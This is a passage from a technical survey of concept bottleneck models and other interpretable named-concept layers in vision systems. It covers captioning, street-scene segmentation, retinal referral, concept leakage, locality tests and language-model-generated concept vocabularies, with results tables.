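Two regions with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2 give the picture a probability of 0.6.

A language model then composed many candidate sentences from the detected words. Up to this step, information about the image passed only through a vocabulary of 1,000 words, but the system then chose among the candidates partly by comparing each sentence with unnamed features of the whole image, so information could bypass the words. This comparison raised the system's BLEU score from 23.6 to 25.7. BLEU, a measure from machine translation, counts the words and short phrases that a caption shares with human-written captions.

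Most other captioning systems soon dropped the word detectors and passed a CNN's unnamed features to an LSTM, a network that reads or writes a sequence one word at a time while keeping a running summary. In *What Value Do Explicit High Level Concepts Have in Vision to Language*, Wu, Shen and colleagues (2016) tested whether these systems worked well because of their lack of named concepts or despite it, by adding a layer of named concepts between the CNN and the LSTM.

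The intermediate outputs were scores for the 256 most common words in the training captions, counting forms such as "ride" and "riding" as one word. The system ran a CNN trained to predict these words on the whole image and up to 50 regions, then kept the highest score for each word. The LSTM that wrote the caption received the 256 scores once, before the first word, and no other information about the image. It could choose from 8,791 words, so captions were not limited to the 256 words in the bottleneck.

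The table compares inputs to the LSTM on COCO, a large collection of photographs with five human captions each. BLEU-1 counts single words, and CIDEr gives more weight to distinctive phrases.

| What the LSTM received | BLEU-1 | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|
| CNN features learned from ImageNet | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| CNN features adjusted to predict the 256 words | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| 256 word scores, from SVMs on those adjusted features | 0.69 | 0.82 |
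| 256 word scores, from the network that looks at regions | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| The true words from human captions | 0.80 | 1.07 |

The named layer improved the captions. The second and third rows use the same CNN features, so the gains of 0.01 in BLEU-1 and 0.09 in CIDEr come from turning those features into word scores. The larger gain, from the third row to the fourth, came from a better word predictor that examined regions of the picture.

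Giving the LSTM both the word scores and the CNN features lowered BLEU-1 to 0.71. The extra features cannot have removed information, so they must have made the task harder to learn. Wu and colleagues suggested that the named layer helps by discarding image details irrelevant to the text.

These measures also favor a layer trained on common caption words. On the official COCO test, the system beat human-written captions on 13 of 14 measures, which suggests that the measures are a poor guide to caption quality.

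Wu and colleagues used the same 256 scores to answer questions about pictures. On a collection with one-word answers, accuracy was 61.38 per cent, compared with 58.34 for the adjusted CNN features. On a larger collection with open-ended answers, it was 55.84 per cent, compared with 55.34. An earlier system that read only the question had already scored 48.89 per cent on the larger collection, which left little room to measure what the named layer contributed.

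Because each score had a name, the team could also use knowledge stored as text. They used WordNet, a database of relations between words, to expand the 256 scores to 9,762, so that a picture with a high score for "bed" would also get a fairly high score for related words. This added no information about the picture, but it raised accuracy on the open-ended questions to 57.62 per cent. In a separate test, accuracy on questions that begin with "why" rose from 7.77 to 9.88 per cent.

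### A change of motive

Both captioning teams wanted better captions and answers. By 2018, other researchers were adding layers with human-nameable outputs mainly to make a network's decisions understandable, and were willing to lose some accuracy to do so.

Interpretability had not been the main reason for using attributes in 2009. Lampert and colleagues needed them to recognise animals for which they had no pictures, and Kumar and colleagues used them to make face verification more accurate. Marcos, Lobry and Tuia (2019), in *Semantically Interpretable Activation Maps*, borrowed the structure of Lampert and colleagues' system and noted that its inventors had not designed it for interpretability. Bucher, Herbin and Jurie (2018), in *Semantic bottleneck for computer vision tasks*, called the vectors produced by attribute systems other than Lampert and colleagues' "not intelligible at all".

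Attributes were already useful to people in some of the earlier work. Farhadi and colleagues' system could report that a bird had no visible head, and search by words depended on users understanding the attributes. The bigger change was in the features available without them. In 2009, a designer could hope that attributes would improve on hand-designed features. By 2018, a CNN already supplied good unnamed features, so a named layer was worth adding only if people could use it to check the system.

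### Replacing the picture with text

Bucher and colleagues took the most literal approach to a readable layer. Their system describes a photograph in ordinary English and then classifies or retrieves it from the description, an idea that other researchers revived in 2026 with captions as bottlenecks. The system works in five steps:

1. A captioning network writes a sentence about the picture.
2. A second network uses the picture and the caption to write a question.
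3. A question-answering network looks at the picture and answers it.
4. The second network writes another question that takes account of the earlier ones and their answers, until there are ten.
5. An LSTM reads the caption and the ten question-answer pairs and summarises them in 512 numbers, which go to the classifier or search engine.

The team first trained the captioning and answering networks on text written by people, then trained the question writer and the final LSTM together. The question writer first learned to imitate human questions, then learned only from success at the final task. This changed the questions it produced. Dialogues for classification more often mentioned eating, playing and wearing, which point to food, sports equipment and clothes, while dialogues for retrieval more often included questions about colours and numbers.

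The last step receives no image features directly, but it can get information about the image from the questions as well as the answers. From "What colour is the giraffe?", the LSTM can infer that there is probably a giraffe, whatever the answer. Because the question generator takes the image as input and is trained on the final task, it could in principle learn to signal an object through its choice of words, which a reader who checked only the answers would miss.

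The first test was to say which of 80 kinds of object appear in each COCO photograph. The table gives mean average precision.

| What the classifier received | MAP |
|---|---|
| Ten questions and answers | 49.9 |
| Caption | 51.6 |
| Caption, questions and answers | 56.0 |
| CNN image features | 61.1 |
| Caption, questions, answers and image features | 64.2 |
| Caption and answers written by people | 72.2 |

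Performance fell by 5.1 points when generated text replaced the image. Text written by people did better than the image features, so English descriptions of this length can hold enough information for the task. The loss came from the text the networks generated. Li and colleagues had found the same gap between true object names and detector scores in Object Bank.

The text did better in retrieval, scoring 79.9 on a measure that gives most credit to relevant pictures near the top of the results. An earlier method scored 72.7 with image features alone and 75.1 when it also used a generated caption. However, a picture counted as relevant if its human captions resembled those of the query picture, which favours a system that compares text.

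Bucher and colleagues also tried correcting the description by hand. In one search, they changed two answers, replacing the zebras with cows and raising the number of animals by one, and the system searched again with the edited text. They showed only this example and did not measure how reliably such edits work.

### Spotting failures by reading the description

The team then tested whether the text helps people predict the classifier's mistakes. For each of 1,000 photographs, participants saw the picture beside the generated text and marked two kinds of error: objects missing from the text, such as a horse, and objects mentioned in the text but absent from the picture, such as a car when the picture showed a kitchen.

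The classifier made 1,202 mistakes on these photographs. Participants flagged 864 labels as wrong and were right about 521 of them (60 per cent), which was 43 per cent of all the mistakes. They found 308 of the 614 cases where the classifier missed an object, but only 213 of the 588 where it wrongly reported one as present.

Discarding the flagged labels, about 4 per cent of the total, raised mean average precision from 54.3 to 84.2. Using an automatic detector to discard 7 per cent gave 79.8, while discarding the same share based on the classifier's own confidence gave only 66.1. The detector used the image as well as the text, so the text may not account for all of the detector's advantage.

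This is good evidence that errors in the text tend to become errors in the labels, but weaker evidence that people need the text, because participants could also see the photograph. Someone who sees a photograph of a kitchen with the predicted label "car" can reject the label without reading a caption. The study had no group that saw only the photograph and the predicted labels.

### A concept layer in a street-scene network

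A driving system has to label every pixel, for example as road, car or person, which an English description of the whole photograph doesn't do. In *Interpretability Beyond Classification Output*, Losch, Fritz and Schiele (2019) inserted a layer of named concepts into PSPNet, an existing network that assigns each pixel of a street scene to one of 19 classes. They called the result a *semantic bottleneck network*.

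The concepts came from Broden+, a collection of pictures in which people had outlined objects, parts and materials. The researchers judged 70 of its 377 parts and materials relevant to streets: 59 parts, such as a person's torso or a car's headlight, and 11 materials, such as brick and skin. They left out whole objects because a "car" concept, for example, would have made the final decision trivial and moved the unexplained step to an earlier layer.

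To build the network, they chose a point at which to cut the trained PSPNet and trained a linear detector for each concept on the features there, leaving the earlier layers unchanged. They then inserted the detectors at the cut and retrained only the layers after them. These later layers receive only 70 maps, one per concept, with a score at every position. Since training on the final task never adjusts the detectors, it cannot make them detect something other than the concepts they are named for, as joint training may have done in Branson and colleagues' bird system.

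The main measure of accuracy is *intersection over union*. Suppose bikes cover 100 pixels and the network labels 80 pixels "bike", 60 of them correctly. The two areas together cover 120 pixels, so the score is 60/120, or 50 per cent. Averaging over the classes gives small, rare classes as much weight as roads and buildings.

The original PSPNet scored 78.5 per cent. Training it for as many extra rounds as the new networks received lowered this to 76.2, which makes 76.2 the fairer comparison. With the concept layer after the network's fourth block, the score was also 76.2, although 70 concept scores had replaced 1,024 unnamed features at each position. In a later position, after the "pyramid" stage that gathers information from the whole scene, it was 72.8. The number of concepts mattered a great deal at that point:

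| Concepts in the layer | Mean intersection over union |
|---|---|
| 377 | 76.4% |
| 162 | 76.0% |
| 70 | 72.8% |
| 36 | 65.1% |
| 6 | 26.0% |

A named layer therefore need not reduce accuracy if the vocabulary is large enough. But two other results show that accuracy is a poor test of whether the scores measure the concepts they are named after. With 86 or more concepts, irrelevant ones, chosen because they had little to do with streets, worked about as well as relevant ones. Similarly, Torresani and colleagues' "swimmer" classifier had helped to recognise ducks.

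Placing the 70 concepts near the start of the network still gave a score of 74.4 per cent. A linear detector at that depth uses only a small patch around each pixel, which is probably too little to recognise a torso. Its output may be a mixture of edges and colours that is useful to later layers whichever concept it is named after.

Losch and colleagues tested the meaning more directly by removing concepts. They set all positive scores for parts of buildings to zero and ran the later layers again. With the layer after the fourth block, the score for buildings fell from 91.4 per cent to zero, while the score for cars hardly changed. Removing the car concepts reduced the score for cars from 93.9 per cent to zero and the score for trucks from 81.1 to 5.6, apparently because the network recognised trucks largely through the parts of cars.

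In the later position, removing the building concepts left buildings at 25.5 per cent, so other concepts there also carried information about buildings. A person who corrected only the concepts with "building" in their names could not have fully controlled the class.

### Finding errors in the concept scores

The layer was more useful for diagnosing mistakes. Losch and colleagues grouped the network's errors by their concept scores and found three recurring patterns. In one, the concept detectors were wrong. For example, the network labelled construction beacons as people with more than 90 per cent confidence because the "skin" score was over four standard deviations above its average, probably owing to the beacons' colour.

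In another pattern of error, the network detected the right evidence, but the surroundings produced stronger evidence for the wrong class. A person standing between parked cars scored high for parts of people but even higher for parts of cars, and was classified as "car". In the remaining pattern, the network failed to detect the right evidence. For a person in a doorway, the detectors for legs, feet and torso barely responded, although the legs were plainly visible.

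Fixing the beacon error requires a better skin detector, while fixing the error with the person between the cars requires a better decision step. An unnamed layer would not show which repair each error needs.

The team also trained small networks to estimate from the concept scores whether each pixel's label was right. Among the 76.3 per cent of pixels with the highest estimates, 99 per cent of the labels were correct. The usual method, which compares the network's two highest class probabilities, did slightly better, so the concepts made warnings of possible errors easier to explain but not more accurate.

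### A tissue map between scan and referral

The practical case for a readable layer was stronger in medicine. *Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease* (De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues, 2018) described a system that DeepMind and Moorfields Eye Hospital in London built to read three-dimensional retinal scans. The system recommends one of four levels of urgency, from observation to urgent referral.

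The first network labels each point of the scan with one of 15 classes, which cover healthy tissue, signs of disease and faults in the image. The second predicts the diagnoses and the referral from this tissue map alone. The team trained them separately, the first on 877 scans in which specialists had labelled about three of the 128 slices by hand, and the second on the maps of 14,884 scans with known outcomes.

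On 997 new patients, the system chose the wrong referral 5.5 per cent of the time. The two best retina specialists were wrong 6.7 and 6.8 per cent of the time when they had only the scan. The team also trained a network to go directly from scan to referral. Its error rate was also 5.5 per cent, so using the tissue map did not measurably reduce accuracy on this task.

Having two networks instead of one direct network helped when the hospital used a different make of scanner, because the team could retrain the first network separately. Tissue looked so different in the new images that the error rate rose to 46.6 per cent. The team labelled slices from 152 of the new scans, retrained the first network on old and new scans together, and left the second unchanged. The error rate on 116 patients fell to 3.4 per cent, and the retraining needed no referral labels for the new scans.

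In 2009, Farhadi and colleagues wanted to reuse attribute detectors for new classes. De Fauw and colleagues instead kept the decision step and replaced the detectors. Both approaches depend on the intermediate layer keeping the same meaning when the step before or after it changes.

A doctor can also look at the map before accepting the recommendation. Five versions of the first network can produce different maps where the scan is ambiguous, and the viewer shows these alternatives. The team acknowledged that the map has limits. It gives each point a single label, so it may omit information that matters for other diseases. Correcting it would also mean redrawing a region in three dimensions, which takes more work than changing one score, such as the one for "yellow belly".

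### A table of objects for visual questions

In most of these systems, a second network interprets the named layer. *Neural-Symbolic VQA* (Yi, Wu and colleagues, 2018) used an ordinary program instead of a second network for this step. The system was built for CLEVR, a collection of computer-drawn scenes of simple objects and questions about them. One network finds the objects and lists their properties and positions in a table. Another translates the question into a series of operations, which the program carries out on the table.

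Here is an invented scene, for the question "How many metal cubes are left of the red sphere?"

| Place from the left | Shape | Colour | Material |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cube | Blue | Metal |
| 2 | Cube | Green | Rubber |
| 3 | Sphere | Red | Rubber |
| 4 | Cube | Grey | Metal |

The program finds the red sphere, selects the objects to its left, keeps the metal ones, keeps the cubes among them and counts them, which gives 1. If the green cube is actually metal, a person can correct its entry in the table, and the answer becomes 2. The program gets information about the picture only from the table, and anyone can follow each operation.

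The system answered 99.8 per cent of the questions correctly, slightly more than the best systems without a table. But the CLEVR scenes contain only three shapes, two sizes, two materials and eight colours, so the table's vocabulary is complete by design, while a vocabulary for photographs of birds or streets may be incomplete.

### Reading the step after the names

A strict bottleneck ensures that the decision depends only on named quantities, but how it depends on them may still be unclear. Marcos, Fong and colleagues raised this objection to semantic bottleneck networks in *Contextual Semantic Interpretability* (2020). The layers after the concepts form a highly non-linear decoder, which makes the path from concepts to answer difficult to study. The same problem applies to the second retinal network, the LSTMs in the text-based systems, and the 2009 face verifier's final SVM, which had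 a curved boundary.

A person can still change a concept and see how the output changes, as in the removal tests on street scenes. But each test covers only one change to one picture, and the effect may differ when other concepts have different values. With a linear step, a person can see each concept's contribution directly.

Marcos and colleagues had built a linear version in 2019, to predict how scenic people would find photographs of Britain. A CNN produces a map for each of 33 attributes, such as "ocean", "rugged" and "wire". The predicted score is

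y = b + Σᵢ wᵢ (Tᵢ · Aᵢ)

where Aᵢ is the map for attribute i and Tᵢ is a learned template with one weight for each position. Multiplying them position by position and adding the results gives one number, which is then weighted by wᵢ. The constant b can capture the average score. The templates showed, for example, that farmland raised the score in the lower half of a picture and lowered it near the top.

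No photograph in the training data had labels for both attributes and scenery, so the team alternated between two collections, one for each kind of label. They gave the attribute error ten times the weight of the scenery error so that the attributes would keep their meaning. The typical error in the scenery score was 1.01 points, compared with 0.987 for a network without attributes. When the team trained the attribute maps first and then froze them, the error was 1.24, so joint training avoided most of the error added by using attributes.

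Joint training also appeared to improve the attributes, the opposite of the drift it risks. Their average precision rose from 0.331 to 0.418, but the network also received more training on attribute labels, which could explain the gain. In the 2020 system, which used 102 attributes, a network trained on attributes alone scored 0.610 and the jointly trained one 0.601.

Because the contributions add up to the score, some errors were easy to trace. In one picture, the network misidentified a reflection on a lake as ice, which raises the score a lot, so the predicted score was too high. Other errors came from words missing from the list. "Transport" lowers the score, and there was no separate word for a vintage tram, which might raise it.

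A linear step has its own weakness, which Marcos and colleagues pointed out in 2020: each attribute counts the same whatever else is in the picture. A road through mountains and a road through an industrial estate make the same contribution. Their new version first combines attributes into small groups. The value of group i is

zᵢ = Πⱼ aⱼ^(Gᵢⱼ)

where aⱼ is the probability of attribute j, and the weights Gᵢⱼ within a group are never negative and add up to 1. Suppose a group gives equal weight to "climbing" and "natural". A cliff with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.9 gets a value of 0.9. An indoor climbing wall with 0.9 and 0.1 gets √0.09, or 0.3, where a plain average would give 0.5. If either attribute is absent, the group's value is zero.

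The system then adds up the contributions of only the few groups that matter most for the picture. Most of the contribution came from nine groups, built from 27 of the 102 attributes, so the whole decision step fits in one diagram. With five groups per picture, the typical error was 1.018 points, compared with 0.940 for an unrestricted network.

The contrast with the street scenes suggests that making the decision step readable can lower performance. When Losch and colleagues placed their 70 concepts just before PSPNet's final layer, leaving almost no decoder to interpret, the score fell to 65.1 per cent, 11 points below the best placement. Predicting one scenery score is much easier than labelling every pixel, and seems to need less processing after the concepts.

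Missing attributes do not explain every error. People scored one photograph of a graffiti-covered rock face 2.11, and the grouped system rated it far too highly because it recognised ruggedness and climbing but had no attribute for graffiti. The unrestricted network, which could have learned to recognise graffiti, also rated it too highly, at 6.65.

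## Concept bottleneck models from 2020 on, compared with the earlier designs

Each of the 2018 and 2019 systems was built for one task, such as reading retinal scans or rating scenery. In 2020, Koh and colleagues turned the same "classic idea", y = f(g(x)), into a general method. They added a simple way to convert existing networks, a comparison of three training schemes, and systematic tests of what happens when a person corrects the concepts.

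To convert a network, they resize one of its layers so that it has one unit per concept, and add a penalty to the training objective when a unit disagrees with its concept's label. The two steps can then learn in different ways:

- In an *independent* model, g learns to predict the concepts, and f learns to predict the label from the true concepts.
- In a *sequential* model, g learns in the same way, but f learns from g's predictions.
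- In a *joint* model, both learn together by minimising the label error plus λ times the concept error.

When λ is very small, the joint model is almost an ordinary network. The 2018 retinal system had already used sequential training, and Branson and colleagues had compared separate and joint training of bird attributes in 2014.

Koh and colleagues tested the models on identifying the 200 species in CUB-200-2011 from 112 of its attributes. They also tested them on grading arthritis from 0 to 3 in knee X-rays, using ten findings that radiologists record, such as bone spurs. The knee column gives the root mean square error, a typical distance from the right grade.

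| Model | Bird species wrong | Knee grade error |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 24.0% | 0.435 |
| Sequential | 24.3% | 0.418 |
| Joint | 19.9% | 0.418 |
| Standard network | 17.5% | 0.441 |
| Standard network with concepts as an auxiliary target | 16.2% | 0.425 |

The joint model came within 2.4 points of the standard network on birds and did slightly better on knees. The most accurate bird model used concepts only as an auxiliary training target, so correcting its concepts would not change its classification.

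### What corrections achieved

To simulate a radiologist correcting the model, the team replaced predicted findings with the recorded ones. Correcting just two findings per X-ray reduced the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. Corrections also improved bird recognition substantially, but only once the team had corrected several groups of attributes, where one group might be all the wing colours. The team chose these groups at random, so many of the corrections were probably irrelevant to the bird in question.

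Independent models gained the most from corrections, because their decision step had learned from true concept values. When the team gave the concepts too little weight in one joint model for knees, putting in the true values made its grades slightly worse. Users therefore cannot judge from a model's accuracy whether corrections will work. Replacing the knee model's small network with a simpler, linear decision step made corrections less effective, and the team could not explain why. Marcos and colleagues had recommended linear steps because people can read them.

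The bird results are optimistic. Only one worker had labelled each photograph, often inconsistently, so the team took a majority vote within each species and gave every photograph of that species the same concept values. The simulated expert copied these values for the visible parts and never made a mistake, unlike the real users in 2010.

Koh and colleagues also pasted each species onto its own kind of background for training and shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The standard network misclassified 62.7 per cent of the birds and the joint model 48.2 per cent. They explained that the network sees each concept against several backgrounds during training because several species share it. Farhadi and colleagues had reasoned similarly in 2009 when they compared cars with and without visible wheels.

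### Concept leakage

Classemes were useful partly because their scores carried information beyond what their names described. In a concept bottleneck model, this extra information is called *concept leakage*, and it makes corrections to the concept scores unreliable.

Suppose a collection contains American goldfinches and yellow warblers. Both have yellow bellies, so the true value of "yellow belly" cannot separate them. But if the network gives goldfinches a score of 0.99 and warblers 0.90, the decision step can identify every bird from this score alone. A user would read both scores as a confident "yes". If the user confirms a warbler's yellow belly by setting the score to 1, the answer changes to goldfinch.

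Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, sets out two forms of leakage in terms of mutual information:

- Task leakage: I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y)
- Leakage between concepts: I(Ĉᵢ; Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ)

Here Cᵢ is the true value of concept i, Ĉᵢ is the model's representation of it, Cⱼ is another concept and Y is the label. In the example, the true belly value provides 0 bits of information about the species and the score provides 1 bit.

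Leakage is hard to notice because it doesn't lower accuracy. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that predicts "male" by encoding the name of a basketball team in its score for "young". The paper's measure of leakage compares how well learned and true concept values predict the label, starting with the concepts least correlated with the label. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025), Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues proposed a measure based on information theory and tested it mainly on synthetic data. They found that the measure's stability depended on the type of classifier used to estimate the information.

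A low leakage score can also be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports task leakage of 0.052 for a standard concept bottleneck model and 0.108 for one that represents each concept as a probability distribution. Another design, ECBM, scored 0.002 because it predicts the label from the image rather than from its concepts. Each figure comes from a single training run.

### How much the bird concepts can explain

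Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, tested how accurately a model could identify birds from concepts alone. They trained classifiers on the original concept labels for each photograph, without the images. The best classifier identified 37.5 per cent of the birds, whereas concept bottleneck models commonly exceed 70 per cent.

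This is not a strict upper limit, because the labels contain mistakes and a network can detect degrees of a property that a yes-or-no label omits. The audit also casts doubt on the models' high concept accuracy. The majority-vote labels agree with the labels for individual photographs only about 82 per cent of the time. A detector that reported only what was visible would match the majority-vote labels about that often, yet the 2020 models predicted concepts with about 97 per cent accuracy. A model could most easily reach that accuracy by recognising the species and inferring its usual attributes, including those hidden in the photograph.

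Some designs also let information bypass the displayed scores. A *concept embedding model* represents each concept by a list of numbers and shows the user only one score computed from it. One such model identified 76.9 per cent of the birds, but a linear classifier given only the displayed scores identified 69.7 per cent because it lacked the information in the hidden lists. For a standard joint model the difference was smaller, 72.6 against 69.0 per cent, and may have come from training the two classifiers differently.

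Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is necessary. If the list has no concept for scales, a model that uses only the listed concepts may be unable to recognise reptiles. He proposes training models to predict the right label even after a person has set every concept, so that extra information can remain without making corrections harmful. Farhadi and colleagues had faced the same shortage of concepts in 2009 and added 1,000 unnamed splits. Their users could tell which entries had no meaning, but leaked information is harder to notice because it is stored in an entry with an ordinary name.

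*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes a stricter remedy. Standard training requires only that each concept be predictable from its unit. In a "minimal" model, the unit's value must also be predictable from the concept. Goldfinches and warblers would then need the same belly score, because they share the same true concept value, which can't predict which birds get 0.99 and which get 0.90.

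### Concepts detected in the wrong part of the image

In 2014, Jayaraman and colleagues had shown how a classifier trained to recognise "furry" could learn "brown" instead, and had checked which body part a few bird classifiers used. Similar checks on concept bottleneck models began soon after 2020. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) used saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most affect a prediction. The maps highlighted the entire bird for the wing concept and did not highlight the leg for "leg colour". The paper warned that saliency methods might not be suitable for such checks.

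Covering part of the picture is a more direct test. Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, blacked out either the body part a concept describes or an unrelated part. In a standard bird model, covering the described part changed the concept's score by 0.113 on average, and covering an unrelated part changed it by 0.107. In one example, the model still predicted the tail's colour with the tail covered. The difference was larger for objects in everyday scenes (0.144 against 0.095).

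The problem also occurred without correlated training data. Raman and colleagues used simple drawings in which the shape at each position was independent of the others. Seven-layer networks learned every concept perfectly, yet an algorithm could completely change a concept's score by altering pixels elsewhere in the drawing. These changes are far more extreme than anything in a normal picture. On a milder test that compared existing pictures, models trained on more combinations of concepts did better on both birds and drawings. The "furry" classifier had also needed training examples with varied combinations of concepts.

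Deletion tests on newer models gave similar results. *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) removed the region that shows a concept and measured how much of the score remained. Saralajew and colleagues report that models trained without human concept labels kept 87 to 90 per cent of the score.

Saralajew and colleagues then limited the input available to each concept detector. They trained the detectors without species labels, froze them, and fitted a linear classifier to identify the species from the detectors' scores.

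| What each detector sees | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the bird | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| Patches of 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| Patches of 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| Patches of 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 15.9% |

Moving to patches of 33 pixels lowered concept accuracy by about 5 points but species accuracy by 29 points. Most of the species information in the original scores had therefore come from a wider view of the bird. The network also changed, which may account for part of the loss.

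Joint training had the opposite effect. With 33-pixel patches, it raised species accuracy from 43 to 55 per cent but lowered concept accuracy from 90.4 to 70.6 per cent. Branson and colleagues did not check for this effect in 2014.

A detector limited to small patches could still use the wrong one. With majority-vote labels, the strongest response was near the correct body part for 80 per cent of head concepts but only 18 per cent of body concepts. The head is the best clue to the species, and under these labels the species determines every concept. When the team trained on labels for individual photographs, the figures were 59 per cent for the head and 46 per cent for the body, but still only 8 per cent for the tail and 4 per cent for the legs.

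The original bird labels vary within a species, so Farhadi and colleagues' within-class method could have used them. The majority vote of 2020 made the labels more consistent by removing that variation, but it also meant that a bird's species determined every one of its concept labels.

### Vocabularies written by language models

Labelling concepts is expensive, so many designs after 2020 get their list of concepts from a language model. Given the name of a class, GPT-3 might list features such as a black crown or a curved beak. A *vision-language model* such as CLIP, which represents pictures and text in a shared feature space, then estimates how well each phrase fits each picture. This method doesn't need the sellers' descriptions that Berg and colleagues used or the workers that Parikh and Grauman used.

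It can also produce concepts that no picture can show. In *Caption Bottleneck Models*, Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026) found that some bird concepts in other systems described where a species breeds or what it eats. Workers in 2011 had similarly suggested "endangered".

More seriously, the words may not affect accuracy. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, replaced relevant concepts with random strings such as "yeoxs", and with terms from Roman law. The models still identified over 85 per cent of pictures from 100 ImageNet categories.

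The cause is simple algebra. In many of these models, a table of weights W_c turns the image features z into concept scores, and a second table, W_f, turns the scores into labels. The result is

W_f (W_c z) = (W_f W_c) z = W z

With enough concepts, the product W can equal any single weight matrix, so training W_f can reproduce an ordinary linear classifier, whatever words are used for the concepts.

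Tapli and colleagues added a non-linear layer before the concept scores, which prevents this shortcut. Replacing the relevant concepts with random strings then lowered accuracy by about 25 points, to near 60 per cent. Random guessing would score 1 per cent, so a large part of the accuracy does not come from the names.

Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, got a similar result using scores along random directions in a pretrained network's feature space instead of named concepts. On the 100 categories of CIFAR-100, these scores worked about as well as the same number of named concepts. With enough random directions, a decision step can recover the original features from the scores.

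Random controls did much worse in the 2007 semantic search system and in Object Bank. Those systems started from hand-designed features, so much of the learning had to happen in the intermediate step. In a modern pretrained network, that learning has already happened, and even random mixtures of the network's features retain most of the useful information.

To see whether the concepts were right, Schmalwasser and colleagues used artificial pictures whose classes, such as "red striped square", are defined by shape, colour and texture. They compared the trained decision step with a fixed rule that gives the right class whenever the concepts are correct.

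| Source of concept labels | Trained decision step | Fixed rule |
|---|---|---|
| True labels, a quarter of them randomly wrong | 100% | 98% |
| CLIP | 99% | 54% |
| True labels on pictures of a very different kind | 100% | 21% |
| Grounding DINO, an object detector | 100% | 4% |

The trained step hid almost every concept error because it could learn to use scores that were consistently wrong. With the object detector's labels, the fixed rule did barely better than guessing among the 36 classes.

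The first row is also relevant to Hauptmann and colleagues' assumption that random errors cancel out. Random mistakes in the training labels largely canceled out, but the errors of vision-language models did not, because they depended on what was in the picture. For example, if a model labels every picture of water as containing a boat, a concept layer trained on those labels will learn to do the same.

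Tapli and colleagues also proposed a way to judge a list of words before training. For each picture, they take the 100 concepts that fit best, convert their scores to probabilities and compute the entropy. A good list should have a few concepts that clearly fit, which gives a low entropy. If all 100 fit equally well, the entropy is 4.61. On ImageNet pictures, GPT-3's concepts scored 3.66 and random strings 4.57. On bird pictures, the human-made attribute list scored 4.31 and random strings 4.55, a much smaller difference. The measure depends on how well the vision-language model represents the words, so a poor score may reflect the model as much as the vocabulary.

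### Choosing which concept to ask about

Koh and colleagues corrected bird concepts in random order and left it as an open question whether choosing them by expected information gain would work better. Branson and colleagues had used that rule for birds in 2010. Chauhan, Tiwari and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models*, made the connection, and wrote that the 2010 team had worked in "exactly the same setting". Their system rates each concept that it has not yet asked about:

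score = α × uncertainty + β × influence − γ × cost

Uncertainty is the entropy of the predicted concept. Influence is how much the probability of the current top label is expected to change once the answer is known. The team tunes the weights α, β and γ on separate data. In their tests on chest X-rays, a finding that only a radiologist could judge was assigned a cost ten times that of one anyone could see. The formula subtracts the cost, whereas Wah and colleagues divided by it in 2011.

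Unlike information gain, the influence term averages over the possible answers before measuring the change in probability, so increases and decreases can cancel. Suppose the top species has a probability of 0.5, and a "yes" would make it 0.9 and a "no" 0.1, with both answers equally likely. The average is still 0.5, so the influence is zero. With only two possible species, the same question would supply 0.53 bits of information. The uncertainty term can still lead the system to ask the question.

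Unlike the earlier bird systems, this one replaces the predicted concept with the user's answer, so a user's mistake goes straight into the decision.

Chauhan and colleagues report that their method beat asking questions in a fixed order on birds, chest X-rays and knee X-rays. The size of the gain is unclear, because the abstract gives 5 to 10 per cent after five questions and the results section gives 20 to 25. They also report better results than the 2010 method. All the answers came from the datasets' labels, so the experiments did not test how well the system works when people misjudge a colour.

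### Captions as the bottleneck

In July 2026, Cagliyan and colleagues used much stronger language models to return to Bucher and colleagues' idea of classifying a picture from generated text. For most collections, a 2-billion-parameter model generates five descriptions of each picture, and a program removes the names of classes and broader groups. A separate text classifier scores the classes from each description, and the system averages the five sets of scores.

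The captioning model never trains on the final task, so it cannot learn to signal the answer through its choice of words, as the question writer of 2018 could. Cagliyan and colleagues call their design "leakage-free", which is correct in the sense that the classifier receives only the text. However, the design doesn't ensure that the text describes the photograph accurately. A captioning model that recognises a goldfinch could describe a typical goldfinch, including parts that the photograph doesn't show, and that description would remain after the program removed the word "goldfinch".

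The system identified 76.9 per cent of the birds in CUB-200-2011 and 73.9 per cent of ImageNet pictures. The best listed systems with image features reached 86.7 and 83.7 per cent. The text-only system had the highest listed accuracy on food, at 93.7 per cent, but trailed by 15 points on flowers, where shapes and shades may be harder to put into words. The systems use different underlying networks, so these gaps do not measure the accuracy lost by using text alone.

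The team also tested edits systematically, which Bucher and colleagues had not done. In the 20 classes with the most errors, they added one phrase characteristic of the correct class to each caption. Accuracy rose by 12.2 points on flowers, 13.0 on CIFAR-100 and 13.8 on birds. This shows that the classifier responds to the text, but it is an easy test of correction because the phrase came from the right answer, and a user who didn't know the class could not have chosen it. Nobody checked that the phrase described the particular picture.

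### Which links are documented

Koh and colleagues cited the 2009 systems for faces and animals, several of the deep networks from 2018 and 2019, and Duan and colleagues' method of discovering attributes with human help. They did not cite classemes, Object Bank, relative attributes or the 2010 bird system. A citation proves that they knew of the earlier work, but not that they took their design from it. In the table, "cited in 2020" means cited in their paper.

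| Earlier design | What it anticipated | What it lacked | Link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face attributes, 2009 | A decision based on named scores | Tests of corrected scores | Cited in 2020 |
| Animal attributes, 2009 | One list of concepts per class | Labels for individual pictures | Cited in 2020 |
| Classemes, 2010 | Scores that carry more than their names | Scores that users could trust as descriptions | Resemblance |
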